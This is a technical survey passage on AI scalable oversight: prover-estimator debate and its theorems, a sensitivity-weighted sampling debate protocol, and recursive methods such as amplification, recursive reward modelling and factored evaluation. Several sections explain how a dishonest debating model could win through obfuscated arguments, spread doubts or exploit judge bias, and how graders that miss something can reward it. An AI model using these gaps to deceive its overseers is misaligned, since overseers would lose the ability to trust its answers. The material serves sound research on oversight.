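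Bob can do better by lying if the rewards grow too slowly for the argument. Suppose $\rho$ is set to 2 and Alice splits the true claim about 8,053 into eight ranges of eleven numbers. An honest Bob loses the opening reward of 0.25. A dishonest Bob says that the number is composite and its factor is equally likely to be in any of the eight ranges. His estimates agree with each other, so he loses nothing on the split, and in the last round he is off by only 0.125, which halves his loss. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they require stability because without it Bob could be completely wrong about the main claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim.

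### Why the truth earns a reward

The completeness theorem makes two demands on an honest Alice. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her decomposition correctly, and the decomposition must be $\rho$-stable wherever the debate might go. If each condition holds for at least a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of the questions, then on at least $1 - 2\gamma$ of them she has an expected payoff of at least

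$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

Her strategy is to always tell the truth about the current claim and to pick the subclaim on which Bob's probability is furthest off.

Let $e$ be Bob's error on the current claim and $e'$ his largest error on any of its subclaims. By stability, the probability his new estimates imply for the current claim is off by at most $\rho e'$. If that is less than $e$, he has moved towards the truth and Alice collects the difference, so she earns at least

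$$\frac{1}{\rho^k}(e - \rho e').$$

Bob can reduce this payment by keeping $e'$ large. But Alice then takes that error into the next round, where it weighs $\rho$ times as much, and the amount he saved comes due. He can go on postponing the payment until the last round, when human judgment replaces his estimates. Adding up the rounds, an opening error of $e$ costs him at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho^d} - \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}\right)e$$

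more than honesty would. In the debate about 8,053, this is $1/4 - 1/16$, the exact difference between Alice's 0.25 and 0.0625.

In the discussion of the post, Irving pointed out that one can make a problem stable by rewriting it algebraically so that it has any amount of independent evidence. The requirement that Alice can answer the subclaims rules out this shortcut when she has no idea whether the pieces of evidence are true.

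### Why a lie doesn't

The soundness theorem says that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The designer can make the allowance $\eta$ as small as they like, but Bob needs more computation as it shrinks. A prover who answers 80% of the questions correctly can therefore expect at most 80% of the honest reward, plus $\eta$. This holds even if her decompositions are unstable and nobody can tell whether her subclaims are true, as in an obfuscated argument.

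Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, but he doesn't need to know the truth about the subclaims himself. Suppose the debaters have debated thousands of numbers like 8,051, and Alice has noticed that the factor lies in the top quarter of the range 40% of the time. If Bob gives each quarter a 75% chance of not containing the factor, she can always pick the top one and say "too high". She gains 0.75 in 40% of the debates and loses 0.25 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.15. Bob can stop this by lowering his probability for the top quarter to 60% and raising the others to 80%. His estimates for any particular number are still wrong, since each quarter either contains the factor or doesn't, but Alice can no longer gain from the pattern.

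The proof makes many such corrections. Bob starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the truth by at least $\delta$ on average, the proof moves them a small step in the direction the test indicates. A standard result about this procedure, *online gradient descent*, limits the number of corrections to a constant multiple of $2^q/\delta^2$. After the last correction, no such test can distinguish his estimates from the truth by $\delta$ or more on average. Alice's rule for collecting a reward is one of these tests, so she can't expect more than $2\delta$ from any round after the opening.

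Nobody can carry out the procedure in practice, because each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which can take exponential time to find. The proof uses the procedure only to show that a small enough Bob exists, not that training will find him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a version of the protocol. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, though Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory.

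Together, the theorems guarantee that in a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly if the conditions on her decompositions hold for all but a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of them. For $\epsilon = 1\%$, she answers more than 95% correctly, but with $\rho = 4$ and four levels, the conditions can fail on at most about one question in 100,000.

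### The price of estimating every combination

The size of the Bob in the soundness theorem is at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question. The size counts the steps of his computation, and at each step he may consult a copy of Alice.

The factor $2^{3q}$ comes from the $2^q$ combinations in step 4. The number of corrections grows in proportion to $2^q$, each correction adjusts $2^q$ probabilities, and writing out the whole distribution contributes another factor of $2^q$. Adding one subclaim to every split therefore makes the bound more than eight times as large.

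| Subclaims per split, $q$ | $q\,2^{3q}$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 4 | 16,384 |
| 10 | about 11 billion |
| 20 | about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

The theorem therefore treats $q$ as a small constant that doesn't grow with the question. This restriction is awkward because an argument becomes stable by having more support than it needs. A claim that needs only eleven of its twenty subclaims to be true is far more robust than one that needs all four of its subclaims, but the bound for estimating twenty subclaims is more than $10^{15}$ times higher than the bound for four.

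Prover-estimator debate is meant to reduce the number of debates needed. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, a challenger who guesses catches a single false leaf about once in 10,000 debates. If the argument is stable with $\rho = 4$, the difference between honest and dishonest play should start to show after a number of debates on the order of $4^4 = 256$.

Each of those debates can take a lot of computation, though. To keep $\eta$ well below the honest reward, Bob needs an allowance on the order of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, and the $\eta^2$ in his bound then contributes a factor of $\rho^{2(d+1)}$. Searching the whole tree requires checking $q^d$ leaves, so in a deep tree the proven bound beats exhaustive search only if $q$ is larger than about $\rho^2$. For $\rho = 4$, that means at least 17 subclaims per split, at which point $2^{3q}$ alone exceeds $2 \times 10^{15}$. The bound is an upper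 limit, and a trained model that has learned to give good probabilities might need much less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the protocol, published in June 2025, used a stricter idea of stability, in which errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example at the time, if Bob believes every subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

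They argued that an argument could meet this condition if enough independent evidence supported it. The method takes a majority vote at every step, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If three experts are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

But the rules let Bob decide how the mistakes are related, because he may make his probability for one subclaim depend on the truth of the others. He can give each pair of experts a 5% chance of being wrong together and say that otherwise all three are right. Each expert is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time, while the theory requires the majority to be wrong less often than a single expert.

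No other aggregation rule avoids the problem. If some combination of false subclaims would overturn the main claim, Bob can put a 10% probability on exactly that combination. Then no subclaim is wrong more than 10% of the time, but the main claim is also wrong 10% of the time. Halving the error would require $\rho = 1/2$, but the true value of $\rho$ can't be below 1 unless the subclaims make no difference to the answer.

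The corrected version of July 2026 measures stability against every such combination of errors. It allows errors to grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level and makes the rewards grow at the same rate, so Bob is still penalized for an error he postpones. This repairs the guarantee for an honest prover. Soundness, the guarantee against a dishonest prover, doesn't depend on stability, so the flaw in the earlier version didn't affect it.

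The correction also prevents independent evidence from shrinking errors at every level, so the reward for honesty falls as the debate gets deeper unless $\rho$ is exactly 1.

### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

If a proof has $q$ parts and fails when any one of them is wrong, $\rho$ equals $q$, and the protocol needs about as many debates as it would with a challenger who guesses. Suppose an honest prover defends the primality of a number the size of RSA-2048 by halving the range of possible factors 1,024 times. Her reward for telling the truth is $1/2^{1025}$, which is too small for anyone to detect. If the designer lowers $\rho$ to increase this reward, Bob can defeat her by spreading small doubts across many steps.

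An honest prover whose only argument is unstable looks much like a dishonest one, because both receive too little reward. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this, and say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In the discussion of the 2025 post, she wrote that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a protocol that could detect when the debaters would quickly find a flaw if there were one, and would then accept even a long and delicate argument. She also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The 2026 definition no longer excludes these arguments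 outright, but it makes them so resource-intensive that her objection still largely applies.

It is unknown how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, so some delicate arguments may have stable replacements. Jacob Pfau suggested a harder test, in which the judge has to decide whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, but only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

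Debaters could be required to supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and to use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would help if most questions divided cleanly into these two kinds.

### An average guarantee against a known opponent

The prover can also exploit human bias when picking a subclaim. Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks among them, so she could steer the debate towards a true claim with a negative tone. If Bob gives his honest estimate, the biased judge rules against him. If he predicts the judge's answer instead, his estimates may conflict with his earlier ones, which can earn Alice a reward. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. In his view, a protocol like this one speeds up a much larger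 evaluation that would examine every branch, so if human bias would spoil that evaluation, the debate may have the same problem.

Even with an unbiased judge, soundness holds only on average over questions. Li and colleagues point out that the protocol makes the debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions, but doesn't ensure that honesty is their best strategy on every one. If the dangerous pull requests are rare, most or all of them could be in that fraction.

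The estimator also needs to know the prover's strategy. Bob chose 60% for the top quarter in reply to an Alice who had noticed one particular pattern. Another prover might have noticed that factors of numbers ending in 1 tend to fall elsewhere, and Bob would need different probabilities to stop her. Li and colleagues regard this as a considerable weakness. The theorem guarantees that Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but it doesn't guarantee a single strategy that he can follow without knowing Alice's.

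## A fixed rule picks the subclaim: debate by sensitivity-weighted sampling

In October 2026, Li and three colleagues published a protocol in which the challenger can use the same strategy against every prover. (Three of the four had found the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate.) The challenger draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the aggregation rule and the prover's answers, so he doesn't have to know or even suspect which subclaim is false.

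### The protocol

The rules fix the aggregation rule, the number of levels $d$ and a limit $\rho$ on how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts. Alice answers the opening question with yes or no. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and answers each of them. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
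2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to it.

After $d$ levels, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches his.

Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers them, as in the 2018 game. Bob still picks a subclaim, but he no longer needs insight into the subject. He could ignore the prescribed odds, but that wouldn't hurt an honest Alice, because she has given no false answers for him to find. Step 2 doesn't depend on his word either, because everyone can see the aggregation rule and Alice's answers, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

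### A majority of 99 papers

The modelling assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 yes answers are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without having read any of the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false answer. The sensitivity is the inverse of that minimum chance, $66/17 \approx 3.9$.

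If Alice says only 50 papers support the assumption, one false answer is enough to overturn her claim. Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that answer, and the sensitivity is 50.

| Papers Alice counts in support | False answers needed to overturn her claim | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of drawing a false answer if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
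| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

With $\rho = 4$, Alice loses immediately if she counts fewer than 66 papers in support. Suppose only 49 papers support the assumption. Without the limit, she could falsely count one more and hope that nobody checked it. With the limit, she has to falsely count at least 17, so a random draw has a reasonable chance of picking one of them.

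The limit also affects honest provers. If 60 papers support the assumption, the claim is true, but Alice loses at step 2 if she reports 60. She does better by exaggerating. If she reports 66, six of her answers are false, and Bob draws one of those in only one debate out of 11. The guarantees for honest play don't cover this case, because they require Alice to have an honest argument within the limit. She would have to find other evidence, or the designer would have to raise $\rho$ and run more debates.

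Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that we should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and yet fails if a single piece of evidence changes. This defense is persuasive for a literature split 50 to 49, but less so for a legal contract, where one wrong clause can matter.

### Fractional block sensitivity

To calculate the sensitivity for any aggregation rule, fix a claim and its subclaims, and let $f(z)$ be the rule's result when the subclaims' answers are $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_q)$. A *block* $B$ is a set of subclaims, and $z^B$ is $z$ with the answers in $B$ reversed. The block is *sensitive* if $f(z^B) \neq f(z)$. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, but 16 are too few.

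The *fractional block sensitivity* of $f$ at $z$ is the largest total weight that one can place on sensitive blocks without any subclaim carrying more than 1:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to } w_B \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \leq 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $B$ ranges over the sensitive blocks, and a subclaim carries the combined weight of all the blocks that contain it. One can get the same number by putting weights on the subclaims instead:

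$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to } t_i \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every sensitive } B.$$

These two problems are *duals*, so they have the same optimum by a standard theorem. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes them as packing and hitting. The maximization problem is to pack as much weight as possible into the sensitive blocks. The minimization problem is to spread as little weight as possible over the subclaims while giving every sensitive block at least 1.

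For the 66 papers, the minimum is reached by giving each paper a weight of $1/17$, so that any 17 weights add up to 1 and the total is $66/17$. The maximum is reached by giving every group of 17 papers the same weight, scaled so that the weights of the groups containing any given paper add up to 1. The total is again $66/17$, which confirms that neither solution can be improved.

Bob uses the weights on the subclaims and draws subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$. The weights on the blocks help him if he wants to prove that an argument is too sensitive. For example, if Alice counts 50 papers in support, he can list 50 blocks of one paper each, and the judge can see that changing any one of them would overturn the majority.

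The weights needn't be equal. Suppose a finding counts as established if the original study is sound and at least two of its three replications are. Alice says that all four studies are sound. The finding fails if she is wrong about the original study or about two of the replications, so the original gets a weight of 1 and each replication gets $1/2$. The weights add up to 2.5, so Bob draws the original 40% of the time and each replication 20% of the time. If the finding isn't established, he has at least a 40% chance of drawing a false answer. If he drew all four studies with equal odds, that chance would be 25% when only the original study was unsound.

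The concept comes from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines two older measures that show what the fractions add. *Block sensitivity* is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. It is 3 for the 66 papers, because three blocks of 17 leave 15 papers, too few for a fourth. *Certificate complexity* is the smallest number of answers that settle the result for certain. Here it is 50, because a judge who has confirmed 50 supporting papers knows that there is a majority. A judge who accepts 95% confidence needs only 11 random draws.

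In prover-estimator debate, ρ-stability also bounds this sensitivity, but the bound has to hold at the correct answers, which the debaters may not know. Here, Bob calculates the sensitivity at the answers Alice has given, so he can enforce the bound during the debate.

Bob's calculation can be hard. There are more than $10^{15}$ ways to choose 17 papers out of 66, and he can avoid listing them all only because the papers are interchangeable. Without structure like this, the rule has to combine only a few subclaims at a time to keep the calculation manageable.

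### When every part has to be true

Under "all must be true", when Alice says that all the subclaims are true, each one is a sensitive block on its own. Each therefore needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity equals the number of subclaims. If Alice says that all 99 functions in a pull request are correct, Bob can only draw one at random, and if exactly one is faulty, he finds it on average once in 99 debates.

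The same rule gives a sensitivity of 1 if Alice says that the pull request is faulty and names one bad function. Only reversing the answer about that function would change the result, so Bob always draws it. A claim that the pull request is faulty is much easier to defend than a claim that it has no faults.

Repeating each question and taking the majority answer, as *How to Avoid Debate* suggests, protects against slips by the judge, but it doesn't help Bob find a faulty function. With three questions about each of the 99 functions instead of one, a liar can make the majority answer about one function false with two false answers out of 297, so the sensitivity rises from 99 to 148.5. To lower it, Alice needs independent evidence for the claim as a whole, so that the claim would be false only if many pieces were false.

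Limiting each split doesn't exclude every fragile argument, either. Alice can defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. Each split has only two parts and a sensitivity of 2, so she passes step 2 every time. But the debate has about 1,024 levels, and Bob's chance of ending at a factor can be as low as 1 in $2^{1024}$. The designer therefore has to limit the depth of the debate as well.

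### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. If she fails the check in step 1 or step 2, she has already lost. Otherwise, let $B$ be the set of subclaims that she answered falsely.

$B$ can't be empty. If all of Alice's answers were correct, the aggregation rule would return the correct answer to the current claim, contradicting the false answer she is defending. $B$ is also a sensitive block, because reversing the answers in $B$ makes the whole list correct, and the aggregation rule then returns the opposite of the answer she is defending.

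The weights on any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and step 2 has confirmed that all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$. So

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Bob draws a false answer}] = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If he does, Alice starts the next level with another false answer to defend, and the same argument applies. Over $d$ levels, the chance that she is still defending a falsehood when the judge answers, or has lost earlier, is at least

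$$\frac{1}{\rho^d}.$$

The proof does not depend on what the debaters know about the subclaims. Alice gains no extra protection from an obfuscated argument, because Bob does not look for the flaw.

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. About 190 debates are enough for him to catch it with 95% confidence. In general, with $d$ levels, roughly $3\rho^d$ debates are enough.

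If each split has 99 subclaims, a tree with three levels of splits has 970,299 leaves. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer for this tree, as Li and colleagues point out, but the debaters would have to work through all of it. In the new protocol, Alice answers 99 subclaims at each level, or 297 per debate.

Li and colleagues expect the number of levels to grow with the logarithm of the question's length $n$. If there are $\log_2 n$ levels, $4^d$ equals $n^2$, while searching the whole tree takes about $n^{6.6}$ steps. For a question of length 1,000, a million debates is far fewer than the roughly $10^{20}$ steps of a full search, but it is still a great many for one question.

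### What the guarantees cover

An honest Alice with a true claim wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if she has a decomposition that stays within the limit at every split and can answer all its subclaims correctly. If her claim is false, she loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ no matter how she plays. This holds for every question, not just on average, so it covers dangerous pull requests even if they are rare.

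If the oracle never makes mistakes, an honest Alice never loses, so the judge can reject her claim after a single loss. But if a real judge gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. The judge would have to compare loss rates instead. An honest Alice would lose 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, so telling them apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 750 debates.

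Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for an Alice with a suitable decomposition, since she wins every time and can't do better. For Bob it holds only in a looser sense. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a lying Alice can win as many as 63 debates out of 64. And if Bob knows that one paper is a fabrication, he should point to it instead of drawing at random. The theorem shows that Bob's honest strategy will almost certainly expose a false claim over enough debates, even if he knows nothing about Alice.

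### How few questions could be enough

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can catch Alice with far fewer questions to the human-judgment oracle, as long as the oracle is a *black box*, meaning that one can question it but can't see how it arrives at the answers.

Their proof makes the checking as easy as possible. The checker sees the whole decomposition tree, chooses each question in the light of earlier answers, and may talk to Alice as much as it likes. Bob is honest and works with the judge, so the proof treats the two as one checker that asks $m$ questions in total. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. Then for any such checker there is a second set of human answers that reverses the truth of the opening claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

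$$\frac{m}{\rho^d}.$$

A checker that gives the right verdict with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ in both cases therefore needs at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. For $\rho = 4$, three levels and 95% accuracy, this is 58 questions. The sampling protocol needs about 190 debates with one question each, so a better protocol could reduce the number of questions to about a third at best.

The 66 papers show why. However the checker divides its attention among them, some group of 17 receives at most $17/66$ of it. If the flaws are in exactly those 17 papers, there is no majority, but the checker can't notice until it asks about one of them. Alice's statements don't reveal the flaws, because she says the same things as she would if the papers were sound. The same reasoning applies at every level of a deeper tree, so the share of attention that reaches the flaws can shrink to $1/\rho^d$.

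Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal* because the bound applies to each tree, not just the hardest ones. The bound assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 functions depended on the same question about one library version, a single answer would settle all of them. Alice may also find a less sensitive way to split the claim, which would lower the bound.

The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it doesn't show how much of a person's time a debate must take. It is therefore compatible with the very small counts in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which cover only what the judge reads.

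### What a black box leaves out

In the black-box model, Bob knows nothing about whether a person would accept a paper until he asks. An answer about one paper also tells him nothing about the next, because the proof can reverse the answers on any block without changing the rest.

Real judgments are more regular than this. A reader who rejects one study because it had only 12 participants will probably reject another for the same reason. Bob may also notice that several papers share a faulty data set, or that one laboratory reports implausibly tidy results. A protocol that used such patterns could need fewer than $\rho^d$ questions without contradicting the theorem. Li and colleagues also wonder whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems she can. They leave open how either idea would work.

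A well-known result in complexity theory is that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any question in PSPACE, with no opponent. The method turns the computation into a polynomial and evaluates it at inputs that don't correspond to any ordinary question. This works if the verifier has the computation written out in full. Nobody can write out a person's judgment that way, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that one could "read the code" behind it.

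*How to Avoid Debate* considers an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a prover who has committed to false oracle answers will almost certainly fail a check at one random point. The verifier therefore needs only one query, even if the computation is very sensitive to errors. The paper presents this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but it is unknown whether human judgment has any comparable structure.

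The other option is to keep the black box and restrict the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* reports a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses a black-box oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. The paper therefore also considers computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, as does *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). Li and colleagues show that such a computation always has low fractional block sensitivity, because giving every answer equal weight is enough to cover every sensitive block.

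These protocols have no challenger, and the sampling protocol hardly needs one. Bob only solves a minimization problem and draws a random number. A program that the judge trusts could do both, leaving Alice with no opponent.

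## The overseer splits the task or picks the checks: recursive oversight without an opponent

Without a challenger, the overseer, the person in the judge's position, makes the remaining intermediate choices. He can split the task and get an answer to every part, as in several methods proposed since 2018. Or he can leave the answer whole and pick which details to check, as in a protocol from September 2026.

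### Copies of a model answer the human's subquestions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how iterated amplification trains a model:

1. A person receives a question and asks a fixed number of subquestions, one after another.
2. A copy of the model answers each subquestion.
3. The person reads the answers and decides how to answer the original question.
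4. The model learns to predict the person's final answer from the original question alone.

At the start, the copies answer at random, so the person gets only the easiest questions right. Once the model has learned those, its copies can help with slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The model doesn't have to learn the splits, and it may end up answering the whole question in a quite different way.

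To decide which of two public transit designs is better, the person might first ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much money a more reliable service is worth. Christiano and colleagues have no outside measure of a good answer, so the training goal is defined only by how the person splits the question and combines the results. Whoever controls these two choices therefore also controls what the model learns to aim for.

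In a debate, each debater answers subquestions while defending an answer to the main question. Here, a copy that estimates construction costs has no side to defend, but nobody is assigned to find its mistakes either. A wrong estimate goes into the person's answer, which the model then learns from.

The person also gives up some control during training. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how he would combine the answers. This model generates most of the training data. They expect a sophisticated enough model could also take over the search for useful subquestions.

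They tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model is given a rearrangement of 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after the rearrangement is repeated up to 63 times. The program splits a question about 12 repetitions into two questions about six, the second starting where the first ended. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They queried the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas training on correct answers required tens of millions of them.

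So the method can work when every split is right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, for two reasons. The combined answer to a harder question is right only if several easier answers are right, and the model never quite matches the combined answers it learns from. A question about 63 repetitions is four splits away from one about three, so both kinds of error can occur four times.

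### Assistants help the user grade

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar recursion to grading. In reward modelling, a user rates some of an AI system's work, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards. This fails when the user can't rate the work. In *recursive reward modelling*, assistants trained the same way on easier tasks help the user rate it.

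Their example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so the user splits the grading among assistants. One summarizes the plot, another checks the spelling and grammar, and others report on the characters and the prose. The user then combines the reports into a rating. The user can also train the assistants, because a plot summary is easier to judge than a novel.

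The split has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for passages copied from other books, a novel full of them can still get a high rating, and training then encourages copying. In theory, the aggregation rules in debate exclude splits like this. A user who divides up the grading of a novel has no such rule and no challenger to tell him that his list is incomplete. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose the split and another could point out what it omits, which would bring back part of the challenger's job.

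As the recursion continues, the user does a smaller share of the work and leaves more details to the assistants. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling as removing humans from the loop entirely after the first round. That seems too strong, since in the original proposal the user gives feedback on every new system, with more and more help. The 2025 paper also argues that people can't easily split very complex tasks. It proposes training a stronger AI to break a task into parts that a human-level AI can judge. The model would then choose how to split the task, a choice that Christiano and colleagues relied on to convey human goals.

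The 2018 proposal leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next system. There has been little evidence since. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the methods proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. For agents in production, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step rewards.

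### Judges who each see one step

William Saunders and four colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tried a related method, *factored evaluation*, with people in every role. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step in this argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim passed only if every step passed.

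Unlike in amplification, the overseers don't control the split, because an expert who may be defending a false claim builds the tree.

| | Who splits | Who answers | Who combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The person, or a model that imitates him | Copies of the model in training | The person, or the same imitator |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user, perhaps with a model's help | Assistants from earlier rounds | The user |
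| Factored evaluation | An expert who has read the text | Judges who each see one step | A fixed rule: every step must pass |

The judges examine every step, so nobody has to pick one, and it doesn't matter if a challenger can't locate the flaw in an argument.

Ought analysed 49 trees with about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the trees, the researchers could set cut-offs for a valid step so that 11 claims passed, ten of them true. But the other 14 true claims failed, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. With a different pair of cut-offs, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates.

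In eight of the nine trees for false claims that passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he had discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but he was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because he could answer only with quotes, and a quote can't show that evidence is missing. In the structured debates at OpenAI, by contrast, debaters could object to the step from the supporting claims to the conclusion.

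Missing context also helped false claims. One review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits the false claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread over the whole review and wouldn't fit into a 200-character quote.

### Eighty-one chances to be wrong

Ought expected larger trees to do better and mentioned a depth of five. If every claim has three subclaims, a tree of that depth has $3^4 = 81$ steps in its bottom layer. Suppose judges assess each step correctly 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that they get all 81 right is

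$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44.$$

So a true claim fails more than half the time, even with excellent judges. Including the 40 steps above the bottom layer reduces its chance of passing to 30%.

If one of the 81 steps is invalid, the false claim passes only if a judge misses that step, which happens at most 1% of the time. When every step has to pass, nearly all the harm from judges' occasional mistakes falls on true claims.

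Using three judges per step and taking a majority vote would raise the 44% to about 98%, but would require 243 judgments. This assumes the judges make mistakes independently, and Ought's judges tended to believe claims in general, including most of the false ones.

A debate over the same tree needs only one of these 81 judgments, because a person or rule picks a path to a single step. Factored evaluation doesn't depend on a good choice of path, but its judges must almost never be wrong.

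### Critiques of critiques

Recursive critique also follows a path, but without opposing sides. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts with two answers to a question. A critic reads both, writes an assessment and gives a new answer. Another critic reads two such critiques along with the original answers, and so on. Each critic decides what in the earlier work deserves attention, and the last critic's answer is the verdict. That critic may reject all the earlier work, whereas a debate judge usually has to choose a winner.

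The hypothesis is that criticizing a critique is easier than criticizing the original answer, because the critique has already identified the important steps. The researchers tested this on 32 people, who answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams and criticized each other's work.

| Who gives the final answer | English reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One person, alone | 49.1% | 66.3% |
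| A critic of two answers | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| A critic of two critiques | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| A critic one level higher | 67.2% | 93.8% |
| Seven people, by majority vote | 57.0% | 85.9% |

The last two rows involve about the same total effort, so the structure seems to add something beyond extra work. The advantage is smaller over the best alternative, a majority vote among lower-level critics, which reached 63.3% in English and 91.2% in mathematics at equal effort. Each test had 64 questions, so the extra level beat the vote by only two or three questions per test.

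People also criticized AI models' answers to questions that the models handled better than they did. In mathematics, people answered 43.8% of questions correctly on their own, 53.1% after reading two answers from a small model, and 56.3% after also reading that model's critiques. Adding another level of critiques lowered their accuracy to 54.7%. Results were also uneven in the other three combinations of model and subject, so more levels didn't reliably help.

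When Wen and colleagues removed the people, most models failed to improve on their own first answers. On questions it often got wrong, Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly about 56% of the time when one of the two answers it saw was right, but found the right answer only about 1% of the time when both were wrong. A mistake that both answers share can therefore pass through every level, because no participant has a reason to dispute it. Qwen2.5 14B is much weaker than current models, and the researchers suggest that training for this task would help.

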